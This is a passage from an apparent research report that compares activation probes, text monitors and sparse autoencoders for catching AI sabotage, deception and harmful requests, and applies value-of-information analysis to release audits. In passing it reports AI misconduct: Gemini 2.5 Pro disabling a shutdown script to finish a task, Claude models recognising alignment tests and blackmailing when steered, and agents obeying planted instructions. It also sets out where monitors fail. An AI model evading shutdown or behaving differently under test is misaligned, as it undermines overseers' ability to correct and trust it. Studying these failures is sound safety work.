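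At a threshold of 30%, adding cholesterol to the model raises net benefit from 0.5150 to 0.5321. Multiplying the difference by (1 − t)/t, where t is the threshold, shows that the model avoids about four procedures per 100 patients, with the number of detected cases held constant. At a threshold of 15%, it avoids 0.31 per 100, so doctors would have to measure cholesterol in more than 300 patients to avoid one procedure. The author would accept that for a cheap and nearly painless blood test, but probably not for an MRI scan.

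The same subtraction works for a probe. In the first invented example, the probe's 16 catches and 49 false alarms make it better than reading nothing at any threshold up to about 25%. But it added only three catches to what a language model found by reading the transcripts. If all 49 false alarms are new, adding the probe is worthwhile only at thresholds below about 6%. At a threshold of 10%, a team with no other detector gains 11 net catches from the probe, while a team already using the language model loses two.

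A team doesn't have to read everything that either tool flags. It can combine the two scores into one estimate of risk, as the cholesterol model does, so that a low probe score can cancel a false alarm from the text monitor. Gao tested combinations like this against monitors that used only visible text, with alarms set for at most 5% false positives:

- For recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations raised the share caught from 38% to 64%.
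- For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the share rose from 61% to 72%.
- For predicting which agents would obey planted instructions, there was no gain. The combined monitor caught one case of 38, and the text monitor caught two.

The gain was largest over the weakest baseline, a classifier based only on the words used. In the other two tests, the text monitor also used predictions from a language model.

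A model computes its activations from the text it receives, so a monitor with the same text and unlimited skill could, in theory, predict at least as well without a probe. Gao gives a short proof. Real monitors have limited skill, so probes can still help, but the benefit may shrink as text monitors improve.

In the newest comparison, probes outperformed text monitors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether they contained a knowing falsehood. They then tested the probes on agents doing office and coding tasks, some of which had also been told to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe's AUROC was only one point higher than the best text monitor's (98.7% against 97.7%), but for the largest Qwen model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps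 than the text monitor did.

This is strong evidence that probes can detect sabotage, but weaker evidence that a developer should add one. The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitor reads. The researchers also set the alarms using the test data. A reviewer needs only one flag to open a transcript, so the gap between probes and text monitors could be smaller for whole transcripts than for individual steps. The study didn't measure what the two catch together or what people do with a flag.

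Sometimes a transcript doesn't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, although only one was telling the truth. No monitor could tell them apart by reading only the words, but a probe could, with an AUROC of 99.5%. Even here, a simple alternative can do well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

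Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have compared less well with simple methods. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than classifiers built on a few SAE features. They had expected the reverse, because a classifier with only a few features has less chance to learn accidental patterns. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. The best single SAE feature usually did clearly worse, and classifiers that used about 20 features matched the probe on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

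SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. Correcting the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. Both studies measured classification and data quality, but not safety decisions.

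In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team later described a case where the simple test was to read the model's written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. Its reasoning made the researchers suspect that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. A laborious study of its activations would have explained almost nothing more.

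Redundancy varies, and it is sometimes low. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and a text classifier than between the scores of two text classifiers. At the same refusal rate, combining the probe with one text classifier let through fewer harmful answers than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the pair that included the probe.

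### Running costs

When problems are rare, even a small cost per transcript can exceed the benefit. With the earlier figures of $20 per reading and $1,000 of damage, the filtered detector's 81 net catches are worth about $80,000 per million transcripts, or eight cents per transcript. The text monitor was worth $5.68 per transcript in the earlier example, where one transcript in 100 was bad. A monitor that costs 50 cents per transcript would therefore be worth buying at that company but not at this one.

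The filter also helps here. If it costs almost nothing and the detector runs only on the 2% of transcripts that pass it, the company can afford about $4 for each of those.

Probes are well suited to the role of filter because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic had reason to care. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the company's earlier system, reports that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

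| Design | Computing cost, relative to their version of the earlier system | Live traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One larger text classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The saving is large and clear, but any improvement in safety over the design without a probe is uncertain. The last row is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the failure rate of the two text classifiers would give an expected 1.7 failures in that many attempts. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the design without a probe.

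This study comes closer to measuring decisions than the others because refusing is an action, and the researchers counted how often red-teamers still obtained harmful answers. They did not report how many of the refused live requests were harmless, or how those refusals affected users. The best-supported conclusion is that the probe provides similar protection with an eighth of the computation, which is a good reason to use one even if it detects nothing new.

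Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google reached a similar result for requests related to cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

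### When real use differs from the test

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Detector | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
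| Attention probe, which learns which words to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On short prompts, the attention probe looks about as good as the others, but it missed seven-eighths of the long harmful requests. A developer that tested only short prompts would not have known this. The window-based probe solved most of the problem without the expensive training, so the failure is specific to certain probe designs.

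Whether a summary score reveals this failure depends on how it weights false alarms against missed attacks. In their main results, Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Flash had the best score, and the plain attention probe came ninth. They had earlier used a ratio of 50 to one but dropped it because the detectors missed too many attacks. Under that ratio, Flash came eighth and the attention probe came third, even though it missed 92% of long harmful requests. For the invented detector, with one bad transcript in 10,000 and a threshold of 2%, the right ratio would be about 204 to one. When problems are that rare, a detector can score well mainly by hardly ever raising an alarm. The weighted score resembles net benefit, but it uses error rates on chosen test sets rather than counts of real decisions.

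An alarm setting can also fail to carry over to new cases. In Gao's test with planted instructions, alarms set to give at most 10% false positives had false positive rates of 19% to 20% on new cases. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the 19% less than 0.2% of the time.

A detector may have learned the wrong property. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) helped to establish linear probes as a way of detecting strategic deception, though they did not study decisions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes drawn from that work and other sources. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to recognise obedience instead of truth would classify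 the true answer as false and the false one as true. All eight probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind.

Many of the probes also failed when models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. How much this failure matters depends on the decision. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if the model's ordinary assistant persona would disagree with it. That definition makes sense for protecting users from misinformation, but a team looking for agents that deceive their operators might prefer a probe that ignores role-play.

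A company may not notice when its detector starts missing most problems. Suppose the invented detector, used without a filter, drops from 95% sensitivity to 12%, which is about the attention probe's sensitivity on long prompts. Nearly all its flags were already false alarms, so the number of flags falls only from 10,094 per million transcripts to 10,011. Checking the unflagged transcripts would hardly help, because reading 10,000 of them at random would cost $200,000 and find, on average, less than one of the 88 problems the detector missed.

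## When is an interpretability study worth its cost before a decision?

A developer preparing to release a model can nearly always pay for one more study of it, but the study takes money and staff and may delay the release. Value of information analysis estimates, before the study begins, how much its result would improve the decision. The developer can then compare that improvement with the study's cost and any delay.

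### One release, worked through

Suppose a developer has to release a model now or delay it. In this invented example, releasing a model with a serious flaw costs $100 million, and releasing a sound one costs nothing. A delay costs $20 million either way and gives the developer time to fix any flaw. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw.

The expected loss from releasing is 10% × 100 = 10. The loss from delaying is 20, so the developer should release. It should delay only if the chance of a flaw is above 20%, the action threshold for this decision.

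The decision analyst Ronald Howard imagined consulting a clairvoyant before a choice like this. If the clairvoyant said the model was flawed, the developer would delay, at a cost of 20. Otherwise the developer would release the model at no cost. The expected cost would be 10% × 20 = 2, compared with 10 without the clairvoyant. The difference of 8 is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any study of the model can be worth for this decision.

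Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an interpretability audit flags 70% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a flaw, and the audit would sort all 1,000 as follows.

| Audit result | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw | Better choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 70 | 90 | 44% | Delay | 160 × 20 = 3,200 |
| No flag | 30 | 810 | 3.6% | Release | 30 × 100 = 3,000 |

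The total cost for 1,000 models is 6,200, or 6.2 per model. Without the audit, the expected cost was 10 per model, so the audit is worth 3.8 per model. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of sample information, because the evidence is usually a sample of data.

If the audit instead flagged 30% of sound models, it would flag 270 of them, along with the same 70 flawed ones. A flagged model would then have a 20.6% chance of being flawed, barely above the threshold. Delaying all 340 flagged models would cost 6,800, and the 30 missed flaws would still cost 3,000. That comes to 9.8 per model, so the audit would be worth only 0.2.

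Net benefit gives the same answers. Each justified delay saves 80, and each needless delay wastes 20. The more accurate audit therefore gains 0.07 × 80 − 0.09 × 20 = 3.8 per model. This equals its net benefit at the 20% threshold, 0.0475, multiplied by the 80 saved by each justified delay.

### The general formulas

Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the expected value of perfect information in 1961, according to *Value of Information* (2017). The health economist Karl Claxton introduced the approach to decisions about medical treatments in 1999 with *The irrelevance of inference*. Like Vickers and colleagues, Claxton rejected significance tests as a way to choose between options, and treated the value of more evidence as a separate question. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how this work influenced NICE, the body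 that advises England's health service on which treatments to use. NICE's 2008 methods guide recommended value of information analysis.

*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas in terms of net benefit. θ stands for the unknown facts, such as prevalence and a tool's error rates, and NB(i, θ) is the net benefit of option i given θ. E is an average over what the decision-maker considers possible, and D is the data a study might produce.

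value of perfect information = E[max NB(i, θ)] − max E[NB(i, θ)]

value of sample information = E[max E[NB(i, θ) given D]] − max E[NB(i, θ)]

Both formulas end with the same term, the result of picking the best option now. In the first formula, the decision-maker learns the facts before picking, while in the second they see the data and update their estimates first. Neither value can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the new evidence. The cost of getting that evidence is subtracted afterwards.

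### Findings that cannot change the decision

Suppose the developer in the example has already run behavioural tests, and the model's good results have cut the chance of a flaw to 1%. Out of 1,000 such models, ten have a flaw. The better of the two audits flags seven of these and 99 of the sound models, so the chance of a flaw after a flag is 6.6%. Because this is well below the 20% threshold, the developer would release the model whatever the audit found, so the audit has no value for this decision.

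The central result of value-of-information theory is that evidence has no value for a decision if no possible finding would change the action. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* that this is true even when the evidence would remove much of the uncertainty. A developer may learn a lot about how its model works from an interpretability study that has no value for the release decision.

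The value of each audit depends heavily on what the developer believed beforehand.

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | Choice without an audit | Perfect information | Audit with 10% false positives | Audit with 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | Release | 8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Either | 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 40% | Delay | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
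| 50% | Delay | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable at the threshold, where the developer is least sure which choice is better. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the developer will delay even after a clean audit, so the audit again has no value.

Good behavioural testing therefore makes an interpretability audit less likely to be worth its cost. At a 1% chance of a flaw, an audit that catches 70% of flaws has value only if it flags fewer than 2.8% of sound models. Even with no false positives, it would be worth just 0.56.

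But the 1% figure assumes that the tests worked. The model may have recognised them, as Opus 4.6 seemed to do in the blackmail scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it did, and that in this case the tests revealed nothing, leaving the chance of a flaw at 10%. A tool that could perfectly detect whether the model recognised the tests would still not change the release decision, because a 10% chance of a flaw is below the threshold. But a finding that doesn't change the final decision can still be worth having if it shows what to investigate next. Here, it could change the decision to run an audit. The audit is worth 3.8 if the model recognised the tests and nothing if it did not, so knowing whether it did is worth 10% × 3.8 = 0.38, before subtracting the cost of the audit.

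The value of evidence therefore depends on the decision it informs. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluated a programme to encourage healthy habits among new university students. Perfect information was worth £39 per student for deciding whether to develop and run the programme, but only £1.71 for deciding whether to roll it out.

### Many decisions, minus the cost

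When evidence informs a choice that people make thousands of times, its value per decision should be multiplied by the number of decisions. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) consider a model that predicts patients' risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Patients with a risk above 2% would get more aggressive treatment. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone aggressively.

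The sample was small, so the ranking might be wrong. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times and treated each result as a possible truth. In 24% of them, treating everyone was the better policy. They calculated how much better it was in each of those cases, counted zero for the rest, and averaged across all 10,000 to get 0.0005, the value of perfect information per patient. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the expected loss from uncertainty about the model is equivalent to 400 missed deaths a year. The researchers concluded that another study was probably justified, since it could often reuse existing data.

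The same calculation applies to the earlier comparison between a probe and a text monitor, where the probe's lead at a 2% threshold was not statistically significant. If the team has no other reason to favour either tool, there is about a 3.5% chance that the monitor is better. Averaged over how much better it might be, the expected loss from choosing the probe is only 0.09 net catches per 10,000 transcripts, worth about $90. A larger comparison is therefore worth paying for only if it costs less than about $90 for every 10,000 transcripts the team expects to review.

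This accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It doesn't account for the risk that future transcripts will differ from earlier ones. Such a difference caused some probes to miss most harmful requests in long prompts. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

The value of perfect information is the upper limit on what a real study can be worth. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2024) estimated that, at the 2% threshold, a new study of 1,000 heart attack patients would capture about four-fifths of that value, and that going beyond 4,000 patients would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, data from the existing 500 patients were already enough to settle the decision, so a new study of any size would have had no value.

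The last step is to subtract the study's cost, which gives what health economists call the expected net benefit of sampling. Fenwick and colleagues recommend first comparing the cost with the value of perfect information. If the study costs more than that, nobody needs to estimate how informative it would be. They also count losses to people who have to wait for a better treatment. *Using value of information to guide evaluation of decision supports* points out that an early attempt to value diagnostic information left out such burdens. For a developer, the main hidden cost is likely to be time. If the better audit delays the release by a month, at a cost of 3, its net value falls from 3.8 to 0.8.

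A developer can also study the audit itself. Suppose nobody has measured how often it flags sound models, and the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The average is 30%, so using the audit untested is worth 0.2. If the developer first measures the rate on models already known to be flawed or sound, it will use the audit if the rate is 10%, gaining 3.8, and ignore it if the rate is 50%, gaining nothing, for an average of 1.9. Testing the audit therefore adds 1.7 to the value of each release decision for as long as the measured rate still applies.

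Safety teams face a similar choice between collecting more examples to train a probe and collecting more to test it. For medical models, *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) extended the value of perfect information to training data. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) extended the value of a sample of a given size to the same kind of data.

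### If nobody knows the chance of a flaw

The obvious objection is that the 10% came from nowhere. Developers release too few models to calculate it, and the answer depends on it.

However, the developer needs only a rough estimate of the chance of a flaw. The better audit can change the decision whenever that chance is between about 3.4% and 43%. If the audit costs 1, it is worth buying when the chance is between about 5% and 40%, so members of a release committee could disagree widely about the risk and still agree to buy it. The audit is never worth more than 9.6, so a developer can turn down one that costs 10 without estimating the risk.

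Medical researchers also have methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) covers how to do this consistently. An expert can express confidence in an estimate as an equivalent amount of experience. In an example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, an expert puts the prevalence of a disease at 30% with as much confidence as if they had seen ten patients, so the analyst treats the estimate as three cases among ten patients. Fenwick and colleagues think leaving an unknown quantity out of the analysis is worse than using expert judgement, because it amounts to assuming that the quantity is known exactly.

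Even with data, the starting assumptions can matter a lot. The 2022 and 2024 heart attack papers both used samples of 500 patients in which 8.6% died, but the 2022 paper's estimate of the value of perfect information was 400 extra deaths correctly predicted per year, and the 2024 paper's was about 1,000. Most of the gap seems to come from the later paper's neutral starting assumption, which treated every possible sensitivity as equally likely. The model had flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died, a sensitivity of 95%. The neutral assumption lowers this to 93%, which removes nearly all of the model's lead over treating everyone. That raises the value of perfect information, because finding out which option is better is more valuable when the two are close.

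If such a mild assumption can more than double the answer for a common disease, estimates for rare AI failures will be much less stable. Suppose one member of a release committee puts the chance of a flaw at 1% and another at 30%. The audit is worth nothing to the first and 5.4 to the second. We can't tell from the calculation who is right, but it shows that they disagree about the model rather than the audit.

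Fenwick and colleagues report that, even in medicine, value of information analysis is still not widely used in real decisions, partly because people find it complex and think it leaves out important uncertainties.

### If the loss is extreme or permanent

High stakes don't make every extra check worthwhile. Some of the harms that worry AI researchers are much larger than a $100 million loss, so the table shows what the better audit is worth as the cost of releasing a flawed model rises, with the chance of a flaw held at 1%.

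| Cost of releasing a flawed model | Action threshold | Choice without an audit | Choice after a flag | Choice after no flag | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2% | Release | Delay | Release | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Delay | Delay | Delay | 0 |

When the possible loss is 1,000, the audit that was useless after behavioural testing becomes well worth having. At 10,000, it is useless again because a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 0.34%, and the developer needs less than 0.2% to justify a release. To reach that level, the audit would have to catch more than 82% of flawed models. When the possible loss is enormous, the most valuable tool is one that rarely misses a problem. A tool may not help even if most of the problems it flags are real.

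Some people prefer the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* notes that decision theory doesn't formally shift this burden, but that prior beliefs often have the same effect. In the last row of the table, for example, the developer has to delay unless it finds strong evidence of safety. People may still disagree about the size of the loss. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest handling ambiguity about a decision by calculating the value of evidence across a class of possible payoffs. If one audit is more valuable than another under all of them, a developer can choose it without settling on one figure for the loss.

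Permanence needs separate treatment, because it affects when to do the study. Suppose again that the audit takes a month and that waiting for it costs 3. The developer could instead release the model immediately, run the audit at the same time and withdraw the model if the audit flags it. Assume that a tenth of the harm from a flaw happens in the first month and that withdrawing the model costs 20, the same as a delay. The expected costs are then:

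- 10 for releasing with no audit
- 9.2 for waiting for the audit
- 6.9 for releasing now, auditing and withdrawing the model if necessary

If the developer can withdraw the model later, it should release it now and audit it at the same time. But it can't take back published weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy of the model. If it plans to publish them, it should wait for the audit first, because an audit after the release would be worthless.

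Health economists draw the same distinction. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) examines when NICE should approve a treatment only for patients in a research programme. The case for this restriction is stronger when general approval would commit money that the health service can't recover, such as spending on buildings, or would make the necessary research harder. But other patients then go without a treatment that may well be the best one. A developer makes a similar trade-off when it gives a new model only to selected testers.

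### If the research informs no decision yet

Most interpretability research is not about a particular release, but it can still improve decisions that nobody has thought of yet. The central result therefore doesn't imply that this research is worthless, because a complete calculation would include those decisions. Judging the research in the meantime is difficult, and interpretability researchers disagree about how to do it.

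Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out in full how they compute their outputs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team instead recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then finding a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It says researchers should try simple methods first. It also says those who prefer to follow their curiosity should set a time limit, often as short as two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

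The team's best argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before SAEs became useful, or for what. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as its comparison of SAE classifiers with linear probes. It decided that SAEs were getting more of the field's effort than they deserved, and doubts it could have concluded this with any confidence from the reconstruction scores.

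The post's main success story used a simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations to suppress this recognition, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with printed messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead, whereas a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be well-intentioned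 or only pretending to be.

Gao also argues that the most dangerous AI systems may be very different from current ones, and that a fix working for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. A developer that understands why a fix works has a better chance of knowing when it will fail. Knowledge that carries over to new models has a higher value of information than a tool that works on one generation, because it improves many more decisions.

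Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress, but the team achieved it by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, and Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A commenter on the post doubts that the goal is attainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and models contain too much detail for that. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes a more hopeful view, noting that biologists also study systems that nobody designed and are not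 discouraged.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised the strongest objection to DeepMind's approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years, as the DeepMind team does, they might have worked on something else. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both claims can be true, since a few breakthroughs could account for much of the total benefit even if they are a tiny share of all projects.

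The disagreement depends on the chance that an ambitious project succeeds and the number of releases that could use its result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the project has a 2% chance of making audits perfect, which would raise their value from 3.8 to 8 per release. If the result applied to 500 future releases, the project would be worth 2% × 4.2 × 500 = 42. A practical project that is certain to add 1 to the value of each of the next 20 releases would be worth 20, about half as much. But the ambitious project's value falls to 10.5 if its chance of success is 0.5%, or to 8.4 if only 100 releases remain. Nobody can estimate the chance of success well. The number of releases depends on how soon the most dangerous systems arrive, and the DeepMind team gives extra weight to work that would be useful within two to five years. Fenwick and colleagues describe the same weakness in medical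 studies, where the results can depend heavily on how many years the analyst counts, and the usual choices of time span have no clear justification.

The history of the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests a partial answer. According to the DeepMind post, the work began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They had no task in mind, and only later found that the steered model blackmailed people more often. The argument about Newton and Darwin is a good reason not to demand a practical purpose before such work begins, but a much weaker reason to exempt the results from testing. Gao also wants measurable progress.

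Tests can still distort what researchers choose to work on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods that take fewer resources, the work that continues is whatever performed best in the comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. DeepMind's proposal partly avoids this because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, the proposal recommends a task in which researchers try to discover a goal that a different team has secretly trained into a model.

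Researchers still disagree about how many people should work on long shots. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. The team takes a milder position in its post. It wants some researchers to continue with basic science and argues only that the next person to join the field would probably do more good with practical work. The team also admits that it is hard to tell whether too many people are already working on reverse-engineering.

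## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

An accurate audit helps a developer only if they interpret it correctly. The calculations so far have assumed that people draw the right conclusion from a tool's output, but experiments suggest that they often don't. Most of the evidence comes from research on explainable AI, in which an AI system recommends an answer and explains it, for example with a heatmap of the words or pixels that most influenced the answer, and a person makes the final decision.

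### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies. An effect size here is the gap between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary, and one experiment can supply several.

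People with an AI's help did much better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But they did 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

Explanations may still help in some cases. The analysis pooled many tasks and kinds of explanation, and results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations may work better with some types of AI than with others, but they had too few studies to check.

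The result depended much more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. People working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows both patterns, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

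### Trust, understanding, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers judge explanations by several outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Trust | How strongly people agree with statements such as "I trust this AI's suggestions" |
| Understanding | How well people can predict the AI's output |
| Agreement | How often people's final answers match the AI's |
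| Correct decisions | How often people's final answers are right |

An explanation can increase trust, understanding or agreement without improving decisions. If people agree more with an AI that is usually right, their average accuracy will rise even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. They may also start accepting wrong answers they would have rejected on their own, which researchers call over-reliance. The opposite error, under-reliance, is ignoring good advice.

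### When people agree more but judge no better

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The advice came from a simple machine-learning model.

| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
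| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Participants scored more than ten points higher when they saw the heatmap with the model's answer than when they saw the answer alone. Those who saw the heatmap agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews. Accepting a random 78.7% of the model's answers and reversing the rest would have scored about 71.2%, so the participants' ability to tell good answers from bad ones accounts for only about one point of their score.

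Even meaningless details made people agree with the model more often. A heatmap of randomly chosen words raised agreement to 73.4%. Telling people that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, also raised it. When Lai and Tan added that this meant the model was right 5 times out of 10, agreement fell back to roughly its level with no accuracy statement. They call agreement "trust", although it measures what people did rather than how they felt.

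People in that experiment did well to agree with the model more often because it was far better at the task than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations also seemed to improve decisions, and in all of them the AI would have done better without the human.

For their own experiment, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer reviews were positive, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people after screening.

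People helped by the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations instead helped people correct the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious.

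Higher-quality explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers wrote or selected these explanations by hand, including counter-arguments for cases where the AI was unsure. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw them said the AI had helped, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Researchers have since reanalysed this experiment and Lai and Tan's to estimate how much of the available information people used.

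Explanations could do harm if they make reviewers agree with a safety tool more often whether or not it is right. The first invented probe in this report raised 65 flags, and only 16 were real problems. Suppose reviewers suspend an agent whenever they accept a flag, and an explanation persuades them to accept an extra 10% of both the real and the false flags. On average, they would make 1.6 more justified suspensions and 4.9 more needless ones. This is an improvement only if missing a problem is more than about three times as bad as a needless suspension.

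### When understanding a model doesn't help

A common argument for interpretability is that people who understand a model will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments. Across them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments, but only some could see how the model calculated them. The simplest version of the model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms.

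People who saw the workings of this simple model predicted its output best. But on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a more complex model without its workings followed that model's.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with typical US prices.

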